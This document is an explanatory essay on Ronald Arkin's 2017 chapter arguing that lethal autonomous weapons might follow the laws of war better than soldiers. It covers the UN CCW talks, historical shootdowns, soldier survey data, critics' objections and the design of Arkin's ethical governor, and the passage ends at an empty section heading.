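# Ronald Arkin's "A Roboticist's Perspective on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems" (2017)

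## What is Arkin's 2017 paper, and what debate was it written for?

"A Roboticist's Perspective on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems" is a thirteen-page chapter by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. It appeared in *Perspectives on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a collection that the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) published in November 2017, just before governments opened formal talks on the subject in Geneva. Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Arkin argues that future systems may obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, and that researchers should keep developing the software that would make them do so.

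Arkin's early book on the subject, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), set out a design for software to stop an armed robot from breaking the rules. He acknowledges in the chapter's first note that portions of the text come from that book. The chapter is a position statement with a short literature survey, and it reports no new experiment. The reference list takes up more than three of its pages.

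The paper has two parts. The first explains why militaries want robots and why they are moving from remote control towards autonomy. Armies want robots so that they can use fewer soldiers per mission, fight over a wider area, extend each soldier's reach, and put fewer people in the most dangerous jobs. They want autonomy because a robot has to keep working when its communications fail, and because waiting for a human decision becomes a greater disadvantage as machines get faster. Arkin infers from these trends that "many experts" believe lethal autonomous robots are inevitable and imminent, though the only expert he cites for this is himself. In the second part, he gives reasons to expect good conduct from robots and reviews research on ethical software.

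### The rules such a weapon would have to meet

Most of the debate concerns three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the formal name for the laws of war. Neil Davison, a policy adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes them in the legal chapter of the UNODA volume. Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians, and must spare fighters who are out of action. Under proportionality, an attacker must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack include a duty to cancel or suspend an attack, even after it has been ordered, on learning that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the harm would be disproportionate.

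A machine would need different abilities to follow each of these rules. Distinction is at least partly a recognition problem, which better sensors might ease. Proportionality requires weighing expected civilian harm against anticipated military advantage, which have no common unit, and precautions depend on a person or machine noticing when circumstances change.

Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how its units may use force, and commanders often make them stricter than international law requires. Arkin wants robots to follow both these rules and international law.

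The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty. Boulanin and Grip explain in *Humanitarian arms control* that states use it to prohibit or restrict weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Its members add protocols for particular weapons, and in 1995 they used one to ban blinding lasers before any army relied on them. Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite this precedent. Members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a negotiation, a report or even the next meeting.

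### What Arkin means by autonomy

Arkin writes that philosophers take autonomy to imply moral agency and free will, which no robot has or will have for quite some time, if ever. He says roboticists mean only that a human has delegated decisions to a machine and programmed it beforehand. Arkin uses the roboticists' sense and borrows his definition of lethal autonomy from a 2008 paper by M. Foss. Under that definition, a machine has lethal autonomy if it can "pull the trigger" without a human starting or confirming the attack, which includes both choosing the target and giving the command to attack.

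Arkin compares the limited authority delegated to the robot with a soldier's. A commander gives each a mission, and any lethal action must serve it. Both must also follow the rules of engagement and the laws of war, which the soldier learns in training and the robot has in its code. In that sense, he argues, a human remains in the loop "at the highest level". He declines to sort weapons by degree of autonomy, and cites a 2012 report in which the US Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to abandon its debate over levels of autonomy.

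Davison's definition, two chapters earlier in the UNODA volume, covers nearly the same weapons: any weapon system that can select and attack targets without human intervention. "Select" includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and "attack" includes neutralising, damaging or destroying it. The ICRC calls selecting and attacking targets the critical functions. A drone that flies itself but waits for an operator to fire does not qualify, no matter how advanced its navigation is. Neither definition requires a minimum level of intelligence.

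Arkin puts the robot in the soldier's place, as something that must itself abide by the law, whereas Davison treats it as a weapon. In Davison's view, the legal duties fall on the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack, and they cannot transfer those duties to a machine. A robot that behaved exactly as a law-abiding soldier would might therefore still fail Davison's test, if the commander who launched it could no longer make the legal judgements.

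By either definition, militaries have had autonomous weapons for a long time. Arkin lists close-in weapon systems (the rapid-fire guns and missiles that ships use against incoming missiles), anti-submarine weapons, cruise missiles, surface-to-air missiles, fire-and-forget missiles, and mines. He counts them all as robotic because they sense their environment and act on it with lethal force. He cites a 2015 count by Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, who found at least 30 nations using or developing such a system.

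The volume's military chapter, by Ajey Lele, describes Israel's Harop, a munition that can loiter for up to six hours and then homes in on radio emissions by itself, so it counts as an autonomous weapon. The chapter also describes the SGR-1 sentry robot on South Korea's northern border, which can detect a target about 3.5 kilometres away. It did not count as autonomous in 2017 because a human operator still gave the order to fire.

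A treaty that banned everything under this broad definition would take away ships' last defence against missiles, so campaigners aim at a smaller class, weapons that operate without "meaningful human control". Many states have adopted that phrase, which means that humans must keep real control over the use of force. The broad definition also helps Arkin's argument, because it lets him present autonomous weapons as already existing and move on from whether to build them to how they should behave.

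That step is weaker than it looks. A ship's gun that fires at anything approaching at missile speed has to distinguish very little, and Lele knew of no weapon designed to decide on its own to engage a human target. The systems in service are good evidence that militaries will let machines decide when to fire, but they are no evidence that a machine can tell a civilian from a fighter in a crowded street. The only device on Arkin's list that responds to people on foot is the anti-personnel mine, which cannot distinguish a soldier from a child.

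### From expert meetings to formal talks

CCW members first discussed lethal autonomous weapons at an informal meeting of experts in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. Wareham (2014), in *Report on Activities*, counted representatives of 86 governments there. Her account is detailed but partisan, since she coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a pre-emptive ban. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan asked for a ban. No delegation admitted to developing fully autonomous weapons, and only the Czech Republic and Israel called them desirable.

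The organisers invited Arkin to speak and paired him for a debate with Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield, chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The programme, kept by Reaching Critical Will in *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts*, lists the debate as "The pros and cons of LAWS". Siegel (2014), in *Ron Arkin and Noel Sharkey debate lethal autonomous weapons at UN*, wrote that the meeting opened with the debate, but Wareham's running order puts it at the end of the first day, after the governments' opening statements and two technical talks.

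Arkin told the delegates that scientists have a responsibility to look for ways to reduce "man's inhumanity to man through technology". He called the human being "the weakest point in the kill chain". He considered a ban premature but supported a moratorium, which the 2017 chapter does not mention. Sharkey answered that after decades of research nobody had a reliable method for making autonomous weapons comply with the principle of distinction. When the chair opened the floor, Jody Williams, a Nobel Peace laureate, asked when the military-industrial complex had ever created a weapon specifically to reduce civilian casualties. A Chinese delegate, speaking personally, worried that people were designing even more lethal ways of killing. Sierra Leone's delegate asked Arkin why he was so optimistic about a machine taking human life.

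Boulanin and Grip report that in November 2014 Russia voiced serious doubt about "the wisdom of continuing the discussion work on this topic". The meetings continued under German chairmanship, from 13 to 17 April 2015 and from 11 to 15 April 2016. The third meeting, in 2016, had a stronger mandate. Earlier chairs could only report on their own responsibility, but UNODA records that in 2016 the experts could agree on recommendations by consensus, and they did.

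That made formal talks possible. In December 2016 the treaty's members set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all of them, to meet for ten days in 2017 with the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill as chair. They planned a first session in April or August and a second in November, according to the decision reproduced in the United Nations' *Final report* (2017). The first session never took place. According to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018), the treaty's president cancelled it because too many members had not paid their dues, above all Brazil, which had paid nothing since 2010.

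On 20 August 2017, the day before that session would have opened, technology executives released the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017). According to the Institute's press release, *Killer robots* (2017), the signatories were 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries. They included Elon Musk and, from Google's DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman (Conn, *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban on Killer Robots*, 2017). They warned that lethal autonomous weapons "threaten to become the third revolution in warfare". The organisers presented the letter as a call for a ban, but its wording is looser. The founders asked governments to find ways to prevent an arms race, protect civilians from misuse of the weapons and avoid their destabilising effects.

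### The UN volume and the first formal session

UNODA's collection was background reading for the November session. In the introduction, Gill calls it "a toolkit to help policy makers better understand the field". According to a notice at the front, the authors speak for themselves and not for the UN. Of the five chapter authors, only Arkin makes a humanitarian case for lethal autonomous weapons.

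Among the other contributors, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, points out in the foreword that states have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, and sees a consensus emerging that humans should not entirely delegate target selection and engagement to machines. Gill asks delegates to establish the facts about the technology and a common vocabulary before they turn to policy. Davison argues that compliance with IHL requires some human control and therefore limits how much autonomy is lawful. Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, examines whether autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start by accident and harder to end, and what the record of past arms treaties implies for a ban. Karolina Zawieska, of the Industrial Research Institute for Automation and Measurements, rejects the analogy between humans and machines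 that makes it seem natural to talk of an ethical robot. Lele, a retired group captain at India's Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses, surveys the systems in service and expects militaries to need effective control over them.

The GGE met from 13 to 17 November 2017 with 86 countries taking part. By the end, 22 of them had endorsed a ban, up from five in May 2014, and Venezuela, speaking for the more than 100 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, urged negotiations on new international law. France and Germany proposed a political declaration followed by a code of conduct, neither legally binding. The United States wanted neither a treaty nor a declaration. Accounts of China's position differ. Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, the daily bulletin of a disarmament group, lists it among the supporters of a legally binding ban, while Wareham reports that it opposed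 any action at that stage.

Delegations also disagreed about definitions. France confined the term to future weapons with no human supervision after activation. Britain reserved it for systems able to understand "a high level of intent" and act on it, which no ship's gun comes close to doing. Egypt thought that existing systems might count, as they do in Arkin's usage. Britain held that a ban was premature until states had defined the weapons, while Israel held that it was too early to define them. Acheson observed that this left those who needed consensus in a catch-22.

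Arkin's central claim had supporters at the session. Israel, the United States and Christopher Korpela, a lieutenant colonel at the US Military Academy who spoke on an expert panel, all cited less collateral damage as a possible benefit of autonomy. But Acheson (2017), in *Losing control*, reports that Egypt asked whether bias in the programming might kill more civilians, and Sierra Leone asked who would be responsible for a malfunction. Korpela replied that civilian casualties come mainly from poor awareness of the situation, which better information would improve, but he did not answer the question about malfunctions.

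Every state that spoke accepted that IHL governs the use of these weapons and that humans must keep some degree of control. Arkin starts from the same premise about IHL, and the dispute was over whether a machine could ever meet its standard. Late on the Friday, the group adopted a report by consensus. According to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*, states affirmed that IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, including any future LAWS, that states remain responsible for deploying new weapons, and that the talks should not hamper civilian research. They left the human-machine relationship and the options for regulation to further discussion. Most delegations complained that the text lacked ambition. A week later, the treaty's annual meeting gave the group ten more days in 2018, when it would still have to decide by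 consensus.

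## Why did Arkin expect robots to follow the laws of war better than soldiers?

Arkin's case has two halves, one about what armies will do and one about how their machines could behave. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

1. Robots spare an army's soldiers and extend its reach, so armies will keep acquiring them.
2. Radio links fail and combat is speeding up, so armies will take humans out of direct control.
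3. Lethal autonomous robots are therefore "an inevitable and imminent development".
4. Soldiers in combat break the laws of war, or kill by mistake, for reasons that lie in human nature.
5. Engineers can build robots without those weaknesses and with better sensors.
6. Future robots may therefore follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, and fewer civilians would die if they did.

Arkin spends only a few lines on the fourth premise in the UNODA chapter. He had argued for it at length some years earlier in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, which also contains his six reasons for the fifth premise in almost the same words.

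Robots could follow the laws of war better than soldiers whether or not autonomous weapons are inevitable. But inevitability affects the standard for judging them. If the weapons are coming anyway, the only task left is to make them comply with the law, and any improvement is a gain. If governments can still refuse them, a law-abiding robot has to be better than other ways of sparing civilians, such as better training or a robot with a human operator.

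### The six reasons

Arkin words the claim carefully. Robots "may be able to" do better than humans, in the future, despite the current state of the art.

Arkin's first reason is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car speeding towards him has to guess whether the driver is a bomber, and if he wrongly guesses that the driver is harmless, he will die. A robot can hold its fire until the threat is clear, because nobody dies if the car destroys it. The philosopher Vincent Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, quotes Joseph Dyer's remark that armed robots "can fire second". Holding fire would prevent shootings out of fear, but the argument assumes that commanders will sacrifice expensive machines, that the robot can estimate its own uncertainty, and that nobody nearby needs its protection. The argument also applies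 equally to remote-controlled robots. Arkin cites press reports from 2010 that blamed drone crews for Afghan civilian deaths, which fear of dying cannot explain because the crews' own lives were not at risk.

Arkin expected better sensors, such as radar that penetrates walls and acoustic and seismic detectors, to prevent killings by mistaken identity. These sensors can reveal that someone is behind a wall, but whether that person is a fighter depends on what he is doing and for whom. Arkin lists telling combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems remaining". Soldiers could also carry many of the same sensors.

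A robot without emotions would not kill for revenge or fire in panic. This is the most persuasive of the six reasons where deliberate crimes are concerned, but it covers only the emotions that lead to killing and omits pity and reluctance, which save lives. To show how hard it is to make a warfighter, Arkin cites interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War, of whom only 15% had fired at enemy positions in an engagement although 80% had the chance. Historians have long disputed that figure, but if it is even roughly right, ordinary human feeling prevents a good deal of killing, some of it presumably unlawful.

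The fourth reason is that robots could avoid what Arkin, citing Scott Sagan, calls "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress settle on a story and then distort new information to fit it. A robot without this habit would spare targets that the evidence already showed to be harmless. Arkin writes that engineers can develop robots that are not vulnerable to it. This assumes that they will not build in an equivalent, such as software that labels a contact early and then acts on the label.

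Robots could also combine information from many sensors and intelligence sources faster than a person can. That would save civilians whom someone else on the same side had already identified, provided the data are right and the computer matches each report to the right object. But this emphasis on speed is in tension with the first reason, which relies on robots waiting before they fire. Armies want autonomy partly for speed, and a commander under attack may well prefer a robot that fires quickly to one that waits.

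Finally, robots serving alongside soldiers could watch them and report abuses, which might deter murder and mistreatment and make them harder to cover up. This assumes that superiors would act on the reports. Müller makes a similar point about drones' records, and says there is plenty of evidence that police officers who film themselves commit fewer crimes, though he cites no study. The comparison is awkward for Arkin because a body camera is not a weapon, and an unarmed robot could monitor soldiers as well as an armed one.

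### The *Vincennes* and Patriot

Arkin's one historical example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988 during a fight with Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving to attack them. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first repeated that the plane had been diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. The Navy's investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the plane had been at 10,000 feet and climbing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

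The ship's own radar correctly showed the aircraft climbing, and the aircraft was transmitting only the correct civilian identification signal. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* traces the confusion to a track number. The captain, Will Rogers, knew the contact as 4474. A nearby American ship, the *Sides*, was tracking the same aircraft as 4131, and the computer on the *Vincennes* assigned that number to the airliner and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, his crew told him that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet but not of the airliner.

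Carlson, the commander of the *Sides*, had already concluded that the contact was an airliner because it was climbing steadily and emitting none of an F-14's electronic signals. He kept this to himself because he assumed the more advanced radar on the *Vincennes* gave its crew better information.

The case partly supports Arkin. A program that read the radar track directly would not have had to ask about it by number, and would have registered the climb. But the computer's renumbering helped to cause the mistake, and the officer who had the right answer kept quiet because he trusted the computer. Knowing that the aircraft was climbing would not have settled whether to fire, either. It was closing on a ship in the middle of a gunfight and had not answered repeated radio warnings, so an autonomous *Vincennes* would still have needed a rule for such a contact, and its programmers could have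 written a bad one. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon's remedies were better displays and psychological testing of operators. Those remedies address how people and computers work together, and the case supports them at least as well as it supports removing the people.

Errors of a different kind occurred during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, examined both incidents in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Arkin lists this study in his references, under the misspelt name "Hawkley", but never cites or discusses it in his text.

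By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 ballistic missile engagements in that war hit friendly aircraft. The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the unit fired on it in self-defence, as the rules then allowed. Commanders then put launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before any shot. Later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found the F-18 and the interceptor hit it.

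The shootdowns did not surprise Hawley, who had written a paper about the dangers in 1992. An investigator told him afterwards that it had predicted everything. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for defending against nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft to hit. At lower altitudes the same logic was "brittle", Hawley's word for software that cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. After the 1991 Gulf War the Army trusted the system more and trained its crews less. Hawley concludes that people are very poor at watching an automated system for hours and then stepping in at the right second, so a weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. He still favours a high degree of automation against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm human operators.

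Neither shootdown came from anger or revenge. The Tornado was shot down because Patriot's operators wanted the system to defend itself. Robots can do without that motive, as Arkin says, but Patriot has a crew to protect, and armies will often place robots near people or equipment they want to keep. The phantom missile resembles scenario fulfilment in a machine, because a wrong label led to an efficient sequence of actions. Arkin could answer that Patriot is only half automated, and Hawley does describe a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and reliable automation. But Hawley thought the technology was not yet good enough to move beyond that middle ground.

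### How badly do soldiers behave?

"Better than soldiers" means little without a measure of how soldiers behave, and the 2017 chapter gives none. Arkin's earlier paper relies mainly on a survey by the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team, which questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between August and October 2006, according to Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*. About 10% reported mistreating non-combatants. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so. Well over a third of respondents would allow torture to save a comrade or obtain important information, and 17% thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. On several questions Arkin gives separate figures:

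| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

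These results are troubling, and their link with anger supports Arkin's point about emotion, but they do not measure unlawful killing. *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) explains that "mistreating" meant stealing, needlessly damaging property, or hitting and kicking. The Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, stressed that troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them. That may be true of torture, but it is hard to reconcile with the 10% who admitted mistreating people or their property. The rest of the survey covers the attitudes of one country's troops in one war.

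Arkin's figures imply that 55% of soldiers would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, but Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, give 44% for the same survey.

Warner and colleagues also found that soldiers' conduct may be easier to improve than Arkin supposed. A follow-up survey in 2007 found about as much misconduct as the first, and the general commanding one multinational division in Iraq then ordered ethics training. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, unit leaders discussed clips from war films such as *Platoon* with their own troops. The researchers compared 397 soldiers from one brigade before the training with 421 from the same brigade about three months after it. The share who reported needlessly damaging or destroying property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report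 a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The study relied on self-reports and had no untrained comparison group, so other changes during the deployment may explain the difference. Still, these results after such brief training cast some doubt on Arkin's conclusion that it "seems unrealistic" to expect normal people to obey the laws of war in battle, "even when trained". A fair comparison would be between robots and soldiers who have had good training.

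Arkin takes twelve causes of civilian deaths from Hugo Slim's book *Killing Civilians*, among them revenge, lust for power, genocidal thinking, collective punishment, military usefulness, recklessness, and error or accident. He writes that these forms of thinking are alien to artificial intelligence. That is true of revenge, but genocide and collective punishment are usually policies, and a robot that follows orders would carry them out more reliably than a conscript. Error and accident are not forms of thinking, and both have occurred with the Patriot missile system. Arkin's argument is therefore strongest for crimes that individual soldiers commit in anger or fear. It is weaker for misidentification, because avoiding that depends on software that can recognise a civilian, and it barely applies to a government that wants civilians dead.

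### Objections from the same volume

Karolina Zawieska, whose chapter follows Arkin's in the UNODA volume, disputes his starting assumption that autonomous weapons are inevitable. She quotes his 2009 book as an example of this view and replies that deployment "is a choice that has yet to be made". She cites Noel Sharkey, Arkin's opponent in the 2014 Geneva debate, who published "The evitability of autonomous robot warfare" in 2012. Müller opposes a ban but also rejects the idea of an unstoppable arms race, pointing out that states have already banned chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines.

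The best reply to Arkin's premise that these weapons are inevitable comes from Paul Scharre's chapter on arms control. He finds that bans work best when a weapon is horrible and has little military value, and that treaties have often collapsed because one or two countries refused to comply. Weapons that react faster than people and work without a radio link could be very valuable, which makes a ban difficult but doesn't make the weapons inevitable. Governments still have to decide whether to use them, and Arkin's prediction about what they will choose should not excuse them from that decision.

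Zawieska also objects to the comparison itself. She thinks people can discuss whether machines uphold ethical principles only because they have come to describe themselves as machines, and she cites Arkin's phrase "ethical processing" as an example. Arkin replies that he doesn't consider robots moral agents and claims only that they might behave better. This is a good answer, since a civilian whom a robot spares survives whether or not the robot is a moral agent, but it doesn't address responsibility. Zawieska fears that distance from the killing would make war more acceptable to those who wage it, and fewer crimes per battle would not make up for many more battles. Müller responds that this is true of any weapon that strikes from afar, and that the risk of war falls again once the other side has it too.

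Her third complaint is that some advocates treat human misconduct as the norm. Arkin's conclusion does not require this, because a robot that committed no crimes would be better even if only one soldier in a hundred committed one. But his rhetoric does leave him open to the complaint, and the 2006 survey can equally well be read as showing that misconduct is the exception, since about 90% of the troops did not report mistreating anyone.

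Scharre is more worried about how machines fail. He writes about accidental escalation, but his point also applies to the laws of war. He allows that an autonomous weapon might be "the perfect soldier" because it never disobeys, but disobedience has sometimes prevented disaster. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disregarded a satellite warning of an American missile attack because it did not fit the wider situation. In 1962 Vasili Arkhipov refused to authorise a nuclear torpedo that his submarine's commander had ordered. Software that performs excellently in the conditions it was designed for may be unable to cope with others. Arkin's best defence is to limit robots to narrow situations and have software such as his ethical governor block any attack that breaks its rules, though the rules cannot help if the robot has misread the scene.

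Scharre's other concern is that many weapons could fail at once, because every weapon of one type runs the same software. A flaw or a hack could affect them all, and each might keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. Soldiers rarely all make the same mistake at the same time. The reply is that engineers can also correct every copy at once, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers unit by unit, but the correction comes only after the first failure. A lower average error rate than soldiers have would therefore not be enough to show that the robots were safer, because there could still be a small chance of a very large massacre.

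Müller reaches a conclusion close to Arkin's despite such worries. He argues that robots do not rape or get angry or afraid, and that whether they can meet the rules of distinction and proportionality is an empirical question. He accepts that robots will make errors because their judgement and common sense are limited, and that identifying individual people as combatants will remain very difficult for some time, though tanks and submarines are easier to identify. He weighs how much less terrible robots would make wars against how much more frequent they would make them, and thinks the balance probably favours robots. But he has no more data than Arkin on how robots would perform.

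## How close did Arkin think the technology was, and was that right?

Arkin ends his survey of ethical software by saying that the field is "still in very early stages of basic research" and that its use in battle is "likely a decade or two away", or between 2027 and 2037. He based this forecast on a handful of prototypes, only one of which controlled a weapon, and it did so in a simulator.

### Why the rules are hard to code

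Arkin's UNODA chapter concedes four difficulties with ethical rules, citing earlier work by James Moor and Bruce McLaren. The rules are abstract, and their terms are imprecise and change meaning with context. Even when a rule plainly applies, it may not determine what to do. Rules also conflict, often with no clear way to decide between them.

Proportionality has all four problems. The rule forbids "excessive" civilian harm but doesn't specify how many civilian deaths are acceptable for destroying a tank. The military advantage weighed against that harm depends on circumstances. Destroying a bridge, for example, gives an attacker a much greater advantage when an enemy column is about to cross it than an hour after the column has crossed. A commander who judges a strike excessive still has to choose whether to use a smaller bomb, attack from another angle, wait, or call the strike off. The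 rule can also conflict with an order to attack or with the commander's duty to protect his own troops.

Arkin also thinks the laws of war avoid the problem of choosing an ethical theory, because people already agree on just war theory as the moral foundation for conduct in battle. That overstates the agreement. Just war theory is a philosophical tradition about when and how people may fight, and it did influence the law. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of ethical software, describes the laws of war as derived from it. But these laws bind states through treaties and custom, whatever philosophy the states hold, and they apply equally to the side whose cause is unjust.

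Some of the law is also hard to put into code at all. In the legal chapter of the UNODA volume, Davison points to the Martens clause, under which custom, the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of the public conscience" still protect people where no treaty covers the case. A programmer can store a map of hospitals, but there is no obvious way to encode the public conscience.

### How the ethical governor works

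Arkin's own answer to these difficulties is the ethical governor, software that checks a proposed lethal action against coded rules and blocks it if it fails. He named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe it as a bolt-on part between a robot's control software and its weapons. It works in this order:

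1. The control software proposes an attack. In the tests it did so for every enemy target it recognised, which left the governor as the only restraint.
2. The governor turns sensor readings, mission orders and outside intelligence into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
3. It checks these statements against prohibitions taken from IHL and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
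4. It looks for an obligation, meaning an instruction from human commanders to attack this kind of target. Without one it blocks the attack, even if no rule forbids it.
5. It searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and release points for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If the harm is still too great for the target's importance, it blocks the attack.
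6. It either lets the attack proceed or suppresses it. When it suppresses one, it reports the reason to the robot's planning software and the human operator.

The loop runs only while humans have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and the robot must have identified the target with enough certainty. In symbols, the governor permits an attack $a$ only if

$$\lambda \ge \tau \;\wedge\; \forall f \in F:\ \neg f(a) \;\wedge\; \exists o \in O:\ o(a) \;\wedge\; H(a) \le L(m)$$

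Here $\lambda$ is the robot's certainty about the target, and $\tau$ is the minimum certainty the mission requires. $F$ is the set of prohibitions and $O$ is the set of obligations. No prohibition may apply, and at least one obligation must. $H(a)$ is the expected civilian harm, and $L(m)$ is the most harm the commanders will tolerate for a target of military importance $m$.

One of the team's simulations shows the whole sequence. A drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs finds an enemy convoy inside its kill zone. There is a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north, and a parked taxi to the south. Attacking the convoy itself violates no prohibition, and the drone has the instruction "enemy convoys must be engaged", so the governor moves on to assessing civilian harm.

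The designers had given the bomb a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and the missile a 20% chance. They had also rated the convoy's military importance as 2 on a scale of 1 to 5. The governor allows no collateral damage at level 1, a low amount at level 2, and any amount at level 5. It rejects every release point from which the blast would damage the hospital, because a prohibition covers it, or the apartments, because the harm would exceed the limit. It finds a point that spares both buildings, so it permits the attack, which will probably kill whoever is in the taxi.

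The program searches for a suitable weapon and position but does not consider waiting. A human pilot might wait five minutes for the taxi to leave, and the legal duty to take precautions could require it, but the program attacks as soon as it finds an acceptable solution. The simulated bomb could also hurt civilians at 2,000 feet, while it damaged buildings only within 500 feet, so keeping the apartment block outside the 500-foot radius does not by itself protect people standing outside the building. The designers acknowledged that all the figures were hypothetical.

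In another simulation, based loosely on a real event, the drone finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral. The governor blocks the attack because a coded rule forbids attacks near cultural landmarks, which include cemeteries. The result is humane, but it depended on the location. That rule would not have blocked the attack if the soldiers had gathered in a field.

The governor solves part of the problem of conflicting rules, because a prohibition always overrides an instruction to attack. It also treats holding fire as always permissible, which is harder to defend when a truck bomb is heading for a market. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) uses variants of the trolley problem, in which every choice hurts someone, to construct situations where a machine provably cannot meet its designers' standards.

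The governor also does not judge proportionality in the legal sense. It minimises harm and compares the result with a limit that people chose before the mission, without knowing about the taxi. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* concludes that "no known ethical governor" could make the inference that proportionality requires. Arkin could reply that commanders already set limits on civilian casualties in advance, but commanders, unlike the governor, can reconsider those limits when the circumstances turn out to be strange.

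### The governor depends on the robot's perception

The larger weakness comes earlier, in the second step. If the robot confidently mislabels a farmer as a fighter, the governor will correctly apply its rules for fighters to the farmer. Arkin and colleagues say that they assume accurate target discrimination, and that this was "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, point out that the governor's test scenarios supplied the relevant information at the start. The tests therefore usefully show that the program follows its rules when it is given the facts, but they don't estimate how often it would kill the wrong person. Fifteen years after the prototype, *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) again raises the question of how anyone can ensure that the robot classifies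 the situation correctly before it applies the rules.

Human Rights Watch made a similar criticism in *Losing Humanity*, its 2012 report calling for a ban. Its example was a mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can recognise that the mother is frightened and the children are playing, but a robot might register two armed people and a third person charging.

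In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, a 2013 essay, Arkin answered that calling such machines impossible does not make them so, and that researchers should find out whether they can be built before governments ban them. He did not claim to have a system ready for the field. He called his laboratory's work, which had been tested in simulation, "baby-steps" towards one, and listed recognising targets and people who are out of the fight among the "profound technological challenges". He thought robots could eventually outperform soldiers in narrow situations, "but not soon and not easily". Schneier (2008), in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, quotes the conclusion of Arkin's original technical report, which had earlier described its first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

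Arkin's team also designed a second program, the ethical adaptor, for mistakes that get past the governor. After each strike it compares the actual damage with the governor's estimate and adds to a running score, which the designers call guilt, though they stress that the robot feels nothing. For each strike the score rises by

$$\text{guilt} = a(\beta - \theta)$$

where $\beta$ is a weighted total of casualties and damage, $\theta$ is a threshold set for the robot, and $a$ is a factor between 0 and 1. As the score rises, the program disables the most destructive weapons first and eventually all of them. In one simulation an unmanned helicopter bombed an enemy unit, expecting no civilian casualties, and troops on the ground then found two dead non-combatants.

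An automatic brake like this is sensible, and few armies take away a soldier's heavy weapons after one bad shot. But it works only after people have died and someone has counted them, and in this case the robot did not count them by itself. The designers also made $a$ smaller for important missions, so the same deaths would restrain the robot less when commanders cared more about the target.

### The other prototypes

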